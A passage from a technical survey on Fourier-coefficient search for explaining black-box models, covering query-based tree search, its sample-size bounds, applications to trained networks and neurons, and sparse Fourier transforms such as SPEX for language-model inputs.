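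F_A(z) = Σ f̂(A ∪ B) χ_B(z), summed over all sets B of the last n − p features.

The Fourier coefficients of F_A are the coefficients in the group, so by Parseval's identity the average of F_A(z)² over z is W(A). Rothvoss proves this for every real-valued f.

F_A(z) is itself an average over y, and the square of an average equals the average product of two independent draws. Therefore

W(A) = average of f(y, z) f(y′, z) χ_A(y) χ_A(y′)

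over independent random choices of y, y′ and z. Each draw takes two queries, on inputs that share their last n − p features and have independent first p features.

We can check the formula on g with p = 1 and features 2, 3 and 4 kept. The output is 1.2 if feature 1 is kept and −0.4 if it is hidden. For the group of sets that contain feature 1, the four equally likely pairs (y, y′) give products of 1.44, 0.16, 0.48 and 0.48, which average 0.64. For the group that lacks feature 1, the products for the two mixed pairs change sign, so the average is 0.16. Other choices of z give either 0.16 or 0.04 for this second group, and the average over all choices is 0.10, as in the table.

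Random examples rarely supply such pairs at the early levels of the tree. Two random inputs agree on their last n − p features with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻ᵖ, so with a thousand features and p = 1, an asker would need about 2⁵⁰⁰ random examples to expect one matching pair. Matching gets easier at deeper levels, and at p = n nothing has to match, but without the early levels the asker doesn't know which of the 2ⁿ sets to examine. With queries, the asker can draw z once and run the model on two inputs that end in z.

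### The two promises and their cost

Suppose that |f(x)| ≤ 1 for every input and that every weight estimate is within θ²/4 of the truth. Both promises then follow:

- The list contains every set with |f̂(S)| ≥ θ. A group that contains such a set weighs at least θ², so its estimate is at least 3θ²/4, which is above the cutoff at every level.
- Every set on the list has |f̂(S)| ≥ θ/2. A group survives only if its true weight is at least θ²/2 − θ²/4 = θ²/4, and at the last level that weight is the square of a single coefficient.

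Rubinfeld and Peng get the same promises with a cutoff of 3θ²/4 and a final check, in which they estimate each surviving coefficient directly.

Sets whose coefficients are between θ/2 and θ in absolute value may or may not be listed. In the run on g, the group without feature 1 has weight 0.10, and the search would keep it if it estimated that weight as 0.13. It could then list {2}, whose coefficient of 0.3 lies between 0.25 and 0.5, but not {4}, whose coefficient is 0.1.

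To count the queries, note first that surviving groups weigh at least θ²/4 and that the weights at one level add up to at most 1. At most 4/θ² groups therefore survive each level, and the search makes at most K = 8n/θ² estimates in total. Each product in the average lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of N such products misses its true value by more than θ²/4 with probability at most 2 exp(−Nθ⁴/32). To keep the probability of any miss below δ, it is enough to take

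N = (32/θ⁴) ln(2K/δ) pairs for each estimate.

The groups at one level can share their queries. The product f(y, z) f(y′, z) is the same for all of them, and only the sign χ_A(y) χ_A(y′) differs, so N pairs per level are enough. The total is

2nN = (64n/θ⁴) ln(16n/(θ²δ)) queries.

Because of this sharing, the queries don't depend on earlier answers, so the asker can send them all in one batch and do the tree search afterwards.

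The total is polynomial in n and 1/θ, but it can still be very large. For a classifier with a thousand features, equally common labels +1 and −1, and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 16 million queries to find interactions that each account for at least a quarter of the variance (θ = 0.5). Lowering the threshold to 1 percent of the variance (θ = 0.1) raises the bound to about 12 billion.

Later algorithms need fewer queries. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) describes one that Bshouty and colleagues published in 2004, building on a method of Levin's. It makes on the order of (n/θ²) log(n/(δθ)) queries, which saves a factor of about 1/θ², or 100 at θ = 0.1. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) uses a version whose query count and running time both grow only as n log n when θ and δ are fixed.

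### Real-valued outputs

The weight formula and the two promises also apply to outputs other than +1 and −1. Minzer (2021), in *Topics in Combinatorics*, states the estimator for any output between −1 and 1 and allows any fixed set of features in place of the first p. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, adapt the search to a real-valued function inside a trained network, where the squared coefficients sum to a constant other than 1. With a rescaled basis, the search also works for masks that keep different features with different probabilities.

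The sample size depends on the output range. If outputs lie between −B and B, we can divide f by B and search at θ/B, so the number of pairs per level grows as (B/θ)⁴. Doubling the range at the same θ therefore requires about 16 times as many queries. Removing a constant offset can save many queries. For scores between 47 and 53, B is 53, but subtracting 50 from each score reduces B to 3 and cuts the bound by a factor of nearly 100,000.

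A few extreme log-probabilities can make B much larger than the typical output. Suppose a model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, except that one mask in 10,000 gives an output of 10. Then B⁴ is 10,000, but the average of f(x)⁴ is at most 2. The variance of the products is never larger than this average, so the asker can avoid depending on B by dividing the pairs into batches, averaging each batch and taking the median of the averages. The number of pairs needed then grows with the average of f(x)⁴ divided by θ⁴. Clipping the extreme outputs is simpler, but it changes the function. By Parseval's identity, each coefficient changes by at most the root mean square of the part removed.

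The threshold must also scale with the outputs. If σ is the standard deviation of the value function and θ = tσ, a heavy coefficient accounts for at least a fraction t² of the variance.

Random errors in the answers are mostly harmless if they are independent and average to zero, because they then also average out of the product of two separate runs. But the two inputs of a pair are sometimes identical (half the time at p = 1). Reusing a stored answer for such a pair multiplies the error by itself, which adds half the error variance to the weight of both groups at the first level. Running the model again avoids this.

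### Choosing the threshold and the sample size in practice

*Implementation Issues in the Fourier Transform Algorithm* (Mansour and Sahar, 1995) describes an early implementation that used far smaller samples than the theorem requires. For each weight, it drew 100 values of z, averaged f(y, z) χ_A(y) over about 5/θ² values of y for each z, and averaged the squares. At θ = 0.03 this takes 560,000 queries per weight, while the formula above gives about 1.4 billion per level. These samples were enough to learn decision trees of depth 3 and 5 on 41 variables without errors.

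Using fewer values of y for each z can make the search slower. Mansour and Sahar learned a formula at θ = 0.05, using a fixed total of 100,000 queries per weight and dividing them between z and y in different ways. The search made 1,329 recursive calls with 500 values of y for each z, and 14,433 with 400. A bias in their estimator explains the jump. The square of a noisy average is too large by about the variance of that average. For a classifier with 400 values of y, this variance is 1/400 = 0.0025 in a group with no weight. Their cutoff, θ², was also 0.0025, so the estimates for even empty groups were close to it. The pair formula removes this bias by multiplying only values from different draws of y.

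A heavy coefficient in a group guarantees only that F_A is nonzero for a share θ of all z, so using only 100 values of z is risky. If that share is 3 percent, 100 draws miss every such z about 5 percent of the time, and the search can lose the set this way at any level.

Mansour and Sahar also found a way to catch bad estimates that takes little extra work. The weights of two halves must add up to the weight of the group they came from, so when the estimates don't add up, the program repeats them. On the majority function of 41 variables, which returns the more common of the two input values, the search without this check missed 8 of the 42 large coefficients, and its predictions were wrong 13.7 percent of the time. With the check, it found all 42 and its predictions had no errors.

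Parseval's identity helps the asker choose θ. The asker can estimate the variance from random masks, then subtract the squares of the coefficients found to estimate how much weight remains below the threshold. If too much remains, the asker lowers θ and searches again, though halving θ multiplies the theorem's query count by about 16.

If we expect about t important coefficients, we can set the threshold at σ√(η/t). Any of those t coefficients that the search misses then account for at most a share η of the variance in total. Kang and colleagues' surrogates for long film reviews had about 82 coefficients. For t = 82 and η = 0.1, the threshold is 0.035σ. With 1,024 words, the formula then gives more than 900 billion queries, even if no output is more than one standard deviation from the mean. The 2004 algorithm would need on the order of ten million, times an unspecified constant in the published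 bound. Query counts this large rule out running the plain tree search with its guarantee intact on long inputs to a language model.

### Decision trees, juntas and DNF formulas

Both guarantees hold for any bounded function, but the listed coefficients may describe it poorly if most of its weight is on coefficients below the threshold. We can rule this out for some classes of functions.

Let L be the sum of the absolute values of all coefficients. The lecture notes *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* show that the squares of the coefficients smaller than ε/L in absolute value sum to at most ε/L times L, which is ε. At most L²/ε coefficients are larger. A search at θ = ε/L therefore finds enough coefficients to approximate f with a mean squared error of about ε.

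A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The tree's function is a sum over its leaves, where each term is the leaf's output multiplied by an AND of the tests on its path. An AND of k tests has 2ᵏ coefficients of size 1/2ᵏ, so their absolute values add up to 1. A tree with m leaves and outputs of ±1 therefore has L ≤ m, and the search learns it with a number of queries polynomial in n, m and 1/ε.

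The same bound covers real-valued trees, with L at most the sum of the absolute leaf values, and ensembles that add up many trees. It becomes less useful as the ensemble grows. For 100 trees with eight leaves each and leaf values of up to 0.1, L can be as large as 80. An error of ε = 0.1 then requires a threshold of θ = 0.00125, which makes the factor 1/θ⁴ about 400 billion.

A decision tree of depth d with outputs of ±1 can be recovered exactly, because every coefficient is a multiple of 1/2ᵈ and rounding accurate estimates gives the true values. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) compares two earlier methods. A randomised algorithm by Feldman takes about 2²ᵈ log n queries, up to smaller factors, and a deterministic version of the Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm takes about 2¹⁸ᵈ log n. At depth 5, 2²ᵈ is about a thousand and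 2¹⁸ᵈ is about 10²⁷.

A k-junta, which depends on only k features, is a decision tree of depth k that tests all of them on every path. If its outputs are ±1, the search recovers it exactly with a number of queries polynomial in n and 2ᵏ. The coefficients of a real-valued junta can be arbitrarily small, so exact recovery is not guaranteed. But at most 2ᵏ of them are nonzero, so L ≤ √(2ᵏM), and the search still gives a good approximation when k is small. Unlike the binary search described earlier, the tree search also works when the function depends slightly on all the other features, provided this dependence stays well below the threshold.

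A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, called terms. Blum, Furst and colleagues prove in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* that the Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm can always predict such a formula somewhat better than chance. To see why, suppose the formula has t terms and outputs +1 when it is true and −1 when it is false. If every term tests more than log₂(4t) features, the formula is true on less than a quarter of inputs, so its average is below −0.5 and the empty set has a heavy coefficient. Otherwise, some term tests at most log₂(4t) features. The formula is true whenever that term is, so the coefficients of the subsets of that term's features, with suitable signs, add up to 1. There are at most 4t of these subsets, so at least one has a coefficient of 1/(4t) or larger in absolute value.

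Jeffrey Jackson later turned this weak predictor into an accurate one by boosting, which runs the search repeatedly and gives more weight to inputs that earlier rounds got wrong. The reweighted function is real-valued, although the formula is Boolean. Boosting is unnecessary if no input satisfies two terms at once, because Khardon (1993), in *On Using the Fourier Transform to Learn Disjoint DNF*, shows that the search then learns the formula in polynomial time, as it does for trees.

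A single search gives mixed results for general formulas. Mansour and Sahar's program learned a random formula with 8 terms and 40 variables from 112 coefficients, misclassifying 1.2 percent of inputs. Moving the cutoff between the two predicted labels from 0 to 0.32 reduced this to 0.07 percent. For a formula with 16 terms, the program still misclassified 9.6 percent of inputs with 186 coefficients.

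These results all measure error on average over random masks, which is a weakness for explanation. For the AND of ten features in the previous section, a surrogate that always outputs 0 meets any error target ε ≥ 0.001, but it is wrong about the unmasked input.

### Mansour's conjecture and the entropy-influence conjecture

Mansour conjectured that for every DNF formula with t terms, some set of at most t^O(log(1/ε)) coefficients carries all but a share ε of the weight. For a fixed ε, this number is polynomial in t. Paraashar and Saurabh (2026) explain in *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* that a proof, combined with a query algorithm by Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and Adam Klivans, would allow polynomial-time agnostic learning of polynomial-size DNF formulas, to any fixed accuracy under uniformly random inputs. Agnostic learning means predicting nearly as well as the best such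 formula, even when the function isn't one. This would matter for trained models, which rarely match a simple formula exactly.

The Fourier entropy-influence conjecture, a more general conjecture by Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai, would imply polynomially many coefficients for any fixed ε. The squared coefficients of a ±1 function add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and draw a random set S. The conjecture is that the entropy of this draw, Σ f̂(S)² log₂(1/f̂(S)²), is at most a universal constant times the average size of S. A DNF formula with t terms has an average set size of order log t, so it would have low entropy, which forces most of the weight onto few sets.

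Both conjectures were still open in November 2026, when Paraashar and Saurabh's paper appeared, but there was progress that autumn. Shmalo (2026), in *Fourier entropy of threshold functions and their compositions*, proves the entropy-influence conjecture for every linear threshold function, meaning a weighted vote with a cutoff, with a constant below 8.937. For a DNF formula in which each feature occurs in at most k terms, Shmalo's bound replaces the constant with 41 + 7 log₂ k. Paraashar and Saurabh bound the entropy of any ±1 function that stays within 1/3 of a function with a small L on every input. To get a second bound, they write the function, with outputs recoded as 0 and 1, as an exact sum of ANDs with nonnegative weights. They note that the terms of an arbitrary DNF formula need not add up in this way, so this bound doesn't by itself prove Mansour's conjecture.

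Even a full proof would not carry over to real-valued models. The function f(x) = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n has a mean square of 1, and its nonzero coefficients all belong to sets with one member. The average set size is therefore 1, but the weight is spread evenly over n sets, so the entropy is log₂ n and the ratio of entropy to average size grows without bound. Each coefficient is 1/√n, so with a thousand features a search at θ = 0.1 returns an empty list, even though the function is only a scaled sum of its inputs.

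## Tree search applied to trained models

The tree search described so far assumes that features are binary, independent and equally likely to take either value. Trained models rarely have such inputs. A table column can have several values, some much more common than others, and neurons inside a network tend to switch on and off together. Researchers who ran the search on trained models had to adapt it, and not every adaptation kept its guarantees.

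### Features with several values

Suppose a feature is +1 in 90 percent of inputs and −1 in the rest. Its average is 0.8, so the parity functions are no longer perpendicular. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.6, changes +1 to 1/3 and −1 to −3, so the feature has an average of 0 and a mean square of 1. If the features are independent, the products of these rescaled values over all sets of features again form a perpendicular basis. Feldman (2012), in *Learning DNF Expressions from Fourier Spectrum*, traces this basis to a 1991 paper and cites a version of the tree search that uses it for any real-valued function with outputs between −1 and 1.

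Koriche and Bounia extend the search to features with more than two values. A feature with c values needs c basis functions: the constant 1 and c − 1 others, which average 0, have a mean square of 1 and are perpendicular to each other. For a feature that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, the two others can be

φ₁ = (−1.22, 0, 1.22) and φ₂ = (0.71, −1.41, 0.71).

The function φ₁ compares the high value with the low one, and φ₂ compares the middle value with the two ends. A basis function for the whole input is a product of one function per feature, and it belongs to the set of features whose chosen function is not the constant. A set of k features therefore has (c − 1)ᵏ coefficients instead of one. The search splits each group into c parts at each level, but by Parseval's identity it keeps at most 4/θ² groups per level, whatever c is.

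For a column such as colour, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are arbitrary labels. Renumbering the colours changes the individual coefficients, and only the sum of squares over all coefficients of one set of features stays the same. This affects a search for large single coefficients. A pair of five-valued columns has 16 coefficients. If their interaction contributes 0.16 to the variance, one basis could put all of it into a coefficient of 0.4, while another could spread it over 16 coefficients of 0.1. At θ = 0.2, the search would find the interaction only in the first basis.

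Rare values also make estimation harder. The rescaled feature above is −3 at its rare value, so the product of ten such features can reach 59,049, although its mean square is still 1. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range, so using it would require enormous samples. Koriche and Bounia therefore estimate each weight by the median of b block averages, the method recommended in the previous section for extreme outputs. Each block contains 64/θ⁴ pairs. For a classifier, the products being averaged have a mean square of exactly 1, so by Chebyshev's inequality each block average is within θ²/4 of the truth with probability at least 3/4. The median can be off by more than θ²/4 only if at least half the block averages are, and with b = 8 ln(1/δ₀) blocks this happens with probability at most δ₀.

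If outputs lie between −B and B, the mean square of the products is at most B⁴, and the blocks must grow by a factor of B⁴. The average of f(x)⁴ could replace B⁴ when all input values are equally likely, but not when some are rare, because an extreme output on an input with several rare values is also multiplied by large basis values.

### From coefficients to a set of features

Koriche and Bounia look for the k features that best determine a classifier's label. They score a set K of features by the error rate from the first section, ½(1 − W(K)), where W(K) is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of f on K and its subsets. To derive this formula, take two inputs x and z that agree on K and are otherwise random. The error rate is the chance that their labels differ, which is ½(1 − average of f(x)f(z)). Once the values on K are fixed, the two labels are independent and have the same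 average, so the average of f(x)f(z) is the mean square of that conditional average. The Fourier coefficients of the conditional average are those of f on K and its subsets, so its mean square is W(K) by Parseval's identity.

Adding feature i to K increases W(K) by the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets that consist of i and members of K. A larger K has more such sets, so a feature's gain never shrinks as K grows. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that adding features never lowers relevance and that relevance has this property of growing gains, called supermodularity. They use this to approximate the smallest sufficiently relevant set to within a constant factor when a fixed dataset stands in for the input distribution. Koriche and Bounia, who took their greedy baseline from this work, object that with many features a fixed dataset covers a negligible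 fraction of the possible inputs. Growing gains are also why greedy selection fails on parities.

For a single prediction, neither property holds. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 if x₁ = −1 or x₂ = +1, and we explain its output at (+1, +1). With nothing fixed, three quarters of inputs get the label +1. Fixing x₁ = +1 lowers the share to one half, so adding this feature makes the explanation worse. Bassan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm for single predictions can guarantee a feature set whose size is within any bounded factor of the smallest. The positive results therefore concern a model's average behaviour.

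Koriche and Bounia call their algorithm the Spectral Explainer. For a target accuracy ε, let ε′ = 2ε/7.

1. Run the tree search at θ = ε′/c^(k/2).
2. For each feature, add up the squares of the coefficients found on sets of at most k features that include it. Drop the feature if the total is below ε′/k.
3. Compute W(K) from the found coefficients for every set K of at most k remaining features, and return the set with the largest value.

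The threshold is this low because K and its subsets can have up to cᵏ coefficients. If each is wrong by at most θ, the squared errors add up to at most ε′², which changes W(K) by at most 3ε′. This error can occur for both the returned set and the best set, and dropping features adds at most another ε′. The total is at most 7ε′ = 2ε, and the error rate changes by half as much. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned set's error rate is therefore within ε of the best possible.

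A set with a high W(K) may not contain an interaction, because three features that act separately can have the same total as three that matter only in combination. Telling the two cases apart requires the coefficients from step 1.

### Traps, tables and costs

Koriche and Bounia tested the algorithm on a target that misleads greedy selection, which they call the synergy trap. The function outputs +1 if one feature, the distractor, is +1, and otherwise outputs the parity of a hidden set S of k − 1 other features. It has the same form as Rubinfeld and Lou's example in the first section, with four coefficients of size ½. The error rate is 3/8 with no features and 1/4 with the distractor, and it doesn't fall again until all of S is included, when it drops to 0. With 16 features, the Spectral Explainer found the full set in all 40 runs. The greedy baseline picked the distractor and stopped because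 adding another feature didn't reduce the error, which left the error at 1/4 in 28 of the 30 runs with k of at least 3.

The 270 runs on tabular datasets in the first section covered 45 combinations of dataset and k, each run six times. The Spectral Explainer found the best set in 246 runs and the greedy baseline in 211. The Spectral Explainer returned the same set in all six runs of each combination, so it was right on 41 combinations, and on the other four it missed a best set that was nearly tied with another. The greedy baseline's answer varied between runs in 21 of the 45 combinations. On tic-tac-toe, where the best three features are the centre and two corners, the greedy baseline always picked the centre first, but at k = 2 it then chose the wrong corner in three of six runs.

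Two details of the set-up limit how far these results apply to real tables. Koriche and Bounia reduced every column to a yes-or-no test, so they tried the method for inputs with several values only on synthetic targets. They also drew the columns independently. For COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, the best three features were "age over 31", "more than two prior offences" and "age under 25". Independent draws of these columns include people who are both over 31 and under 25, so the explanation partly describes the network's outputs for people who cannot exist.

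The guarantee explains little of the good results. Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35. Since the error rate can never exceed 0.5, the guarantee rules nothing out when the best set has an error of 0.15 or more, as it did for four of the nine datasets at k = 5. They also used blocks 1 percent of the size the theorem requires, after trials on hidden parities had no failures even at 0.3 percent. Parities are an easy test because one coefficient holds all the weight. The evidence that the smaller blocks work on trained networks is the comparison with the true optimum, which they computed by running each network on every possible input.

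In that comparison, a run of the tree search at k = 5 took between 4 and 41 minutes, while the greedy baseline finished in a fraction of a second. With 20 features, the search makes about 35 billion queries. But 20 binary features have only about a million possible inputs, and querying each of them once gives every coefficient exactly. At these settings, the tree search needs fewer queries than querying every input only when there are at least 36 features.

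On hidden parities, the number of queries grew as follows:

| Change | Queries multiplied by |
|---|---|
| From 8 to 128 features (k = 3, two values each) | 18 |
| One more feature in the explanation (16 features, two values each) | 4.2 |
| From two to six values per feature (k = 2, 16 features) | 101 |

The search on 128 features took less than four minutes, but a run on real data with about 60 features takes several hours. In the real data, the weight is spread over so many features that step 2 eliminates all of them. No set of k features improves on the empty set by as much as ε, so any answer satisfies the guarantee.

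### Neurons as features

Reing and colleagues apply the search inside a network with a method called Activation Spectroscopy. They treat each neuron in a chosen layer as a binary feature, on or off, and the rest of the network, from that layer to one output logit, as the function. A heavy coefficient on several neurons suggests that the network encodes information in their joint state.

Uniformly random patterns of neurons would almost never occur when the network processes real inputs, so Reing and colleagues set the function to 0 on every pattern absent from the data. They argue that sampling from the remaining patterns is the same as sampling from all patterns, up to a constant factor, so the tree search's guarantees still apply.

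The argument is sound for a single known set S. If D patterns occur in the data, the coefficient of the restricted function is D/2ⁿ times the average of f(x) χ_S(x) over those patterns, and a modest random sample is enough to estimate this average. The argument does not extend to finding S, because the constant factor is exponential in n. By Parseval's identity, the squares of these averages over all sets S add up to 2ⁿ/D times the mean square of f on the data. With 100 neurons and a million patterns, 2ⁿ/D is about 10²⁴. The bound on the number of heavy sets grows by the same factor, so it no longer keeps the search small.

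Weighing a group at level p also requires pairs of input patterns that agree on the last n − p neurons. If no two different patterns in the data agree on those neurons, each pattern can be paired only with itself. Every group at that level then has exactly the same weight, so the weights don't show which groups contain the heavy sets.

A better search on the same data is also unlikely to help. If the data are random inputs with labels from a noisy parity, an efficient search that used only those examples would find the parity, which researchers widely conjecture to be hard. *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations* proves a guarantee for dependent features, but its search makes membership queries on newly sampled inputs.

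### Redundant neurons

Restricting the function to the data also creates heavy coefficients on sets that look more complex than they are. Reing and colleagues give an example with five neurons, in which only four of the 32 patterns occur:

| | First pattern | Second pattern | Third pattern | Fourth pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| x₂ | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| x₃ | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
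| x₄ | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| x₅ | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Output | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

On these patterns the output equals x₃, x₄ and also x₁x₂, and x₅ never changes. Eight sets tie with a coefficient of 4/32 = 1/8: {3}, {4}, {1,2}, {1,2,3,4}, and each of these with neuron 5 added. All other coefficients are 0. The set of all five neurons looks as important as neuron 3, which predicts the output by itself. (Reing and colleagues write that x₃ equals x₁x₂x₄x₅ on these patterns, but that product is always +1.)

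To fix this, they add a filter to the search. Before adding a neuron to a set, the search checks whether the neuron correlates, on the data, with the parity of any subset of the neurons already there, and leaves it out if so. In the example, this removes neuron 5, which matches the constant function, and the set {1,2,3,4}, because x₃ matches x₁x₂. The sets {3}, {4} and {1,2} remain.

These three sets still describe different networks. One network might use neuron 3, while another combines neurons 1 and 2. A single query outside the data would help distinguish them. Switching x₃ to −1 in the first pattern changes the first network's output but not the second's. Reing and colleagues avoid unnatural inputs by restricting the function to observed patterns, but this also rules out the queries that could show which neurons the network uses.

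### What Activation Spectroscopy found

The synthetic tests used a function of four binary variables with one coefficient of size 5/8, three of size 3/8 and twelve of size 1/8. Reing and colleagues compared their method, Activation Spectroscopy, with standard attribution methods, which score variables individually. They measured each method's error as the distance between its importance scores and the true ones. On a trained network, Activation Spectroscopy had an error of 0, while the other methods had errors between 0.03 and 0.11. When they added a variable that never changes, Activation Spectroscopy still had an error of 0, while the others had errors between 0.17 and 0.48 and often ranked the constant variable as the most important. With 96 noise variables added, Activation Spectroscopy had an error of 0.04 with 1,000 samples per estimate and 0.19 with 50. The best competitor had an error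 of about 0.25 in both cases.

The comparison favours the Fourier method because true importance was defined as each variable's influence, which is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients. It still shows that the filter handles constant variables and that the search can find a small function among 100 variables.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Reing and colleagues used the pixels of black-and-white images as features. To tell 0 from 8, the method picked the bar in the middle of the 8, and to tell 1 from 7, it picked the top bar and slant of the 7. To recognise a digit among all ten, it picked pixels along the digit's outline. Two attribution methods gave roughly the same maps for both kinds of task. In a hidden layer, the sets were smaller and more redundant when the network was trained with more dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training. This is plausible because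 such a network can't rely on any one neuron.

The largest model was a version of the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned to recognise emotions in text. The search returned sets of up to four neurons in one of the model's layers. Reing and colleagues changed the activations of these neurons on 6,400 sentences. Changing at least one of the sets altered the prediction 32.4 percent of the time. This figure is hard to judge without the same test on randomly chosen neurons.

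In 0.96 percent of cases, changing a single neuron led to a different prediction than changing the whole set it belonged to. For one sentence about a horror podcast, changing neuron 700 altered the prediction, but changing neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not. Reing and colleagues regard this as preliminary evidence that the joint state of the neurons matters. However, purely additive effects on the logit could also produce this result. If changing neuron 700 pushes the logit across the decision boundary and changing the other two pushes it back, the prediction changes only when neuron 700 is changed alone, even though the neurons' effects on the logit don't interact.

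### A learned error-correcting code

An earlier application had a known answer. TurboAE is a neural network that learned to encode messages so that a receiver can correct transmission errors. Each of its three encoder blocks turns 100 message bits into 100 output bits. Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*, picked one output bit per block and searched for the parities of message bits that best approximate it:

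| Block | Sets found | Coefficients | Threshold | Queries per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one set of five bits | −0.81 | 0.8 | 200 |
| 2 | one set of four bits | 1.0 | 0.9 | 25 |
| 3 | four sets of three to five bits | about ±0.5 | 0.45 | 800 |

The sets agree with formulas from earlier work, in which each output bit depends on only five neighbouring message bits. The search did not use these formulas. With δ = 0.01, the Hoeffding formula from the previous section would require about 1,900, 1,200 and 21,000 queries for the three blocks, and the search again needed only a small fraction of the theoretical sample.

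Devroye and colleagues found the thresholds by trial and error. They fixed 800 queries per estimate and looked for a value at which repeated runs returned the same sets. For block 3, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.375 gave unreliable lists, and 0.4375 gave a stable one. This test is practical when the right threshold is unknown, but a stable list can still be incomplete. For example, the single coefficient found for block 1 accounts for 66 percent of the weight, and the rest lies in sets below the threshold.

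### What limits the scale

In these experiments, the search's success depended more on how concentrated the weight was than on the number of features. The search worked on 100 message bits and on a parity hidden among 128 features, where a few coefficients held most of the weight. It failed on tables with about 60 columns, where the weight was spread out. Someone querying a black-box model usually doesn't know in advance how concentrated its weight is.

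Weight spread over many sets does less harm when the goal is to summarize the whole model. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, use the tree search to estimate how robust and how fair a classifier is. For uniformly random inputs, if each feature flips with probability (1 − ρ)/2, the label changes with probability ½(1 − Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)²). A search that misses sets with a total weight of R gets this probability wrong by at most R/2, however many sets it misses. In all nine combinations of three tabular datasets and three types of model, Ajarra and colleagues' method estimated the difference in outcomes between groups more accurately than uniform sampling did. For logistic regression on COMPAS, its average error was 0.006, compared with 0.077 for uniform sampling.

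For a large model, the time per query also matters. Koriche and Bounia could make billions of queries because their networks had a single hidden layer and processed queries on graphics processors in batches of millions. If a language model answered 100 queries a second, the 35 billion queries for 20 binary features would take about 11 years. Querying all of the roughly one million masks would take about three hours.

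## Designed masks and decoding: sparse Fourier transforms and SPEX

The tree search can send all its queries in one batch, but the batch is huge because the search draws masks at random and estimates every weight by averaging. Sparse Fourier transforms also fix every mask in advance, but they choose the masks so that the answers have a known algebraic structure. If only a few coefficients matter, the algorithm can use this structure to identify the sets they belong to, much as a receiver recovers a message from a damaged signal. *SPEX* applies this idea to language models with inputs of up to about two thousand words.

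### Adding coefficients together in bins

A mask is a string of n bits, with 1 for a hidden feature and 0 for a kept one. With four features, 1001 hides features 1 and 4. If b such strings form the rows of a matrix, adding any selection of rows modulo 2 gives a mask, so the matrix yields 2ᵇ masks, one for each selection.

The parity function of a set S is −1 on a mask that hides an odd number of members of S. On a sum of rows, its value depends only on whether S shares an odd or even number of features with each row in the sum. We can therefore label S with b bits, one per row, where a bit is 1 if S shares an odd number of features with that row. Sets with the same label have parity functions that agree on all 2ᵇ masks, so we can't tell them apart from the model's answers. We say these sets fall in the same bin.

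Let u(ℓ) be the model's output for the selection of rows ℓ, written as b bits. For each label j, the asker computes

U(j) = average of u(ℓ) (−1)^(ℓ·j) over all ℓ = Σ f̂(S), summed over all sets S with label j,

where ℓ·j counts the positions at which both strings have a 1. Engineers call this adding-up of coefficients aliasing. It is usually a nuisance, because it mixes signals that they want to keep apart.

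Take the running example g(x) = 0.8 x₁x₃ + 0.3 x₂ + 0.1 x₄ and the matrix with rows 1001 and 0101. It yields four masks:

| Rows added | Mask | Output of g |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0000 | 1.2 |
| first | 1001 | −0.6 |
| second | 0101 | 0.4 |
| both | 1100 | −1.0 |

The set {1,3} shares one feature with the first row and none with the second, so its label is 10. The labels of {2} and {4} are 01 and 11. The three coefficients are in separate bins, and the formula recovers them. For bin 10, it gives (1.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 1.0)/4 = 0.8. But each bin holds four of the 16 sets, and the value 0.8 doesn't show which of the four it belongs to.

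### Reading a set from its sign changes

Suppose the asker repeats the four queries with feature 1 toggled in every mask, so that it is hidden where it was kept and vice versa. The coefficient of every set that contains feature 1 changes sign, and the other coefficients stay the same. In general, toggling a group P of features, which we call a shift, multiplies f̂(S) by −1 if S and P share an odd number of features. A shift leaves every set in the same bin, so if a bin has only one nonzero coefficient, the asker can identify its set by toggling each feature in turn and checking whether the sign changes.

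With one shift per feature, the bins of g read as follows:

| Bin | No shift | Toggle 1 | Toggle 2 | Toggle 3 | Toggle 4 | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | {1,3} |
| 01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | {2} |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | {4} |

This takes 5 × 4 = 20 queries, and g has only 16 masks, so the method saves no queries at n = 4. Even without repeats, it would query 12 of the 16 masks. If we add 996 features that g ignores, the same procedure takes only 4 × 1,001 = 4,004 queries. It finds all three coefficients exactly, including the 0.1, because nothing else in the bins disturbs the readings.

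### When coefficients share a bin

With more coefficients, some will collide. *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four features and coefficients of 2 on {2}, 4 on {2,3}, 1 on {1,3} and 1 on {1,2,3,4}. The first of its two matrices has rows 0010 and 0001, so it sorts sets by whether they contain features 3 and 4. This leaves {2} and {1,2,3,4} alone in their bins but puts {2,3} and {1,3} together, where their coefficients sum to 4 + 1 = 5. Toggling feature 1 changes the sum to 4 − 1 = 3. A lone coefficient would have kept its size, so the change from 5 to 3 shows that the bin holds more than one coefficient.

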